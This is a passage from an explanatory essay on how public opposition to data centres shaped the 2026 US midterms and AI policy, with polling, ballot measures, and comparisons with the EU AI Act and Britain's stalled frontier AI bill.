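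*Reason* cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue. A fairer test would compare how far votes shifted in places with and without a planned data centre, since Trump's unpopularity affected both.

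### Data centres and distrust of developers

Even if anger about data centres moved votes, that anger did not necessarily come from distrust of the companies that train AI models. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, about 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Research by Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) found that people's support for a large data centre depended most on whether they thought it would make their community a better place to live.

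The timing also suggests a separate cause. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that support for building data centres across the country fell from 65 per cent of voters in March 2025 to 45 per cent in December and about 36 per cent in April 2026, all before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Electricity bills had already helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

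Change Research also asked some voters a question about data centres that mentioned AI, and asked others one that described data centres only as places that store and process information. Opposition was 55 per cent when the question mentioned AI and 51 per cent when it didn't. The small gap could mean that AI hardly affects people's views of data centres, or that people think of AI whether or not a pollster mentions it.

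The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) makes the first reading more likely. Between its spring and summer surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49 to 61 per cent, but the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI did not change.

Distrust of AI and opposition to data centres are connected. Voters in the CBS exit poll who expected AI to do more harm than good generally opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about technology companies and inequality. People who distrust a distant company can vote on a planned data centre and take their objections to a local council that has to hear them.

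On 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Talking Points Memo's count, ranging from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to outright bans in Ohio. Reason's count includes one more defeat. These votes are much clearer evidence of public opinion than the congressional races, because people were deciding on one issue without having to choose a party.

None of these measures requires developers to test models, report incidents or give evaluators access. A company that cannot build in Ohio can rent computers elsewhere. Enough bans could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but they would slow careful developers as well as careless ones. The most obvious legal effect of distrust was therefore on planning rules, which do little about the dangers Coxon described.

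### How politicians reacted

Candidates changed their positions before the election. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, though the campaign group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who criticised his pause as "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. In PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026), the Associated Press noted that few people had heard of a data centre two years earlier.

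Culpepper's theory predicts that when an issue attracts wide public attention, politicians of both parties move towards the voters' position, and the industry loses influence even where the candidates it backs win. The theory predicts election winners less well. In the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than the industry's money.

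It is uncertain whether this will carry over from data centres to frontier models. Some newly elected members know the subject well. Wiener won a House seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won one in Colorado. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that AI could cause extinction. But a member can satisfy angry voters by opposing a data centre or raising taxes on one, and leave the testing of models to committees that few people watch, where the companies' expertise would again give them influence.

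### Europe and Britain

The European Union began regulating AI before there was a backlash. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models before the EU adopted the law in 2024. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law.

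Lobbying nearly changed the outcome in Europe too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving such models to self-regulation, after European start-ups, including France's Mistral, had warned that binding rules would hold them back. The final text kept the binding duties. Europe had few large AI developers of its own to protect, and its officials had long regulated product safety, which probably made it easier to legislate while most voters were paying little attention. Public attention can help a government overcome an industry's resistance, but a government that already wants to regulate may not need it.

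Labour won Britain's 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In September 2026 the government still had no frontier AI bill. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only with the developers' cooperation. Most Britons dislike AI companies, but that dislike hardly varies by party, so no party would obviously gain by making the delay an election issue.
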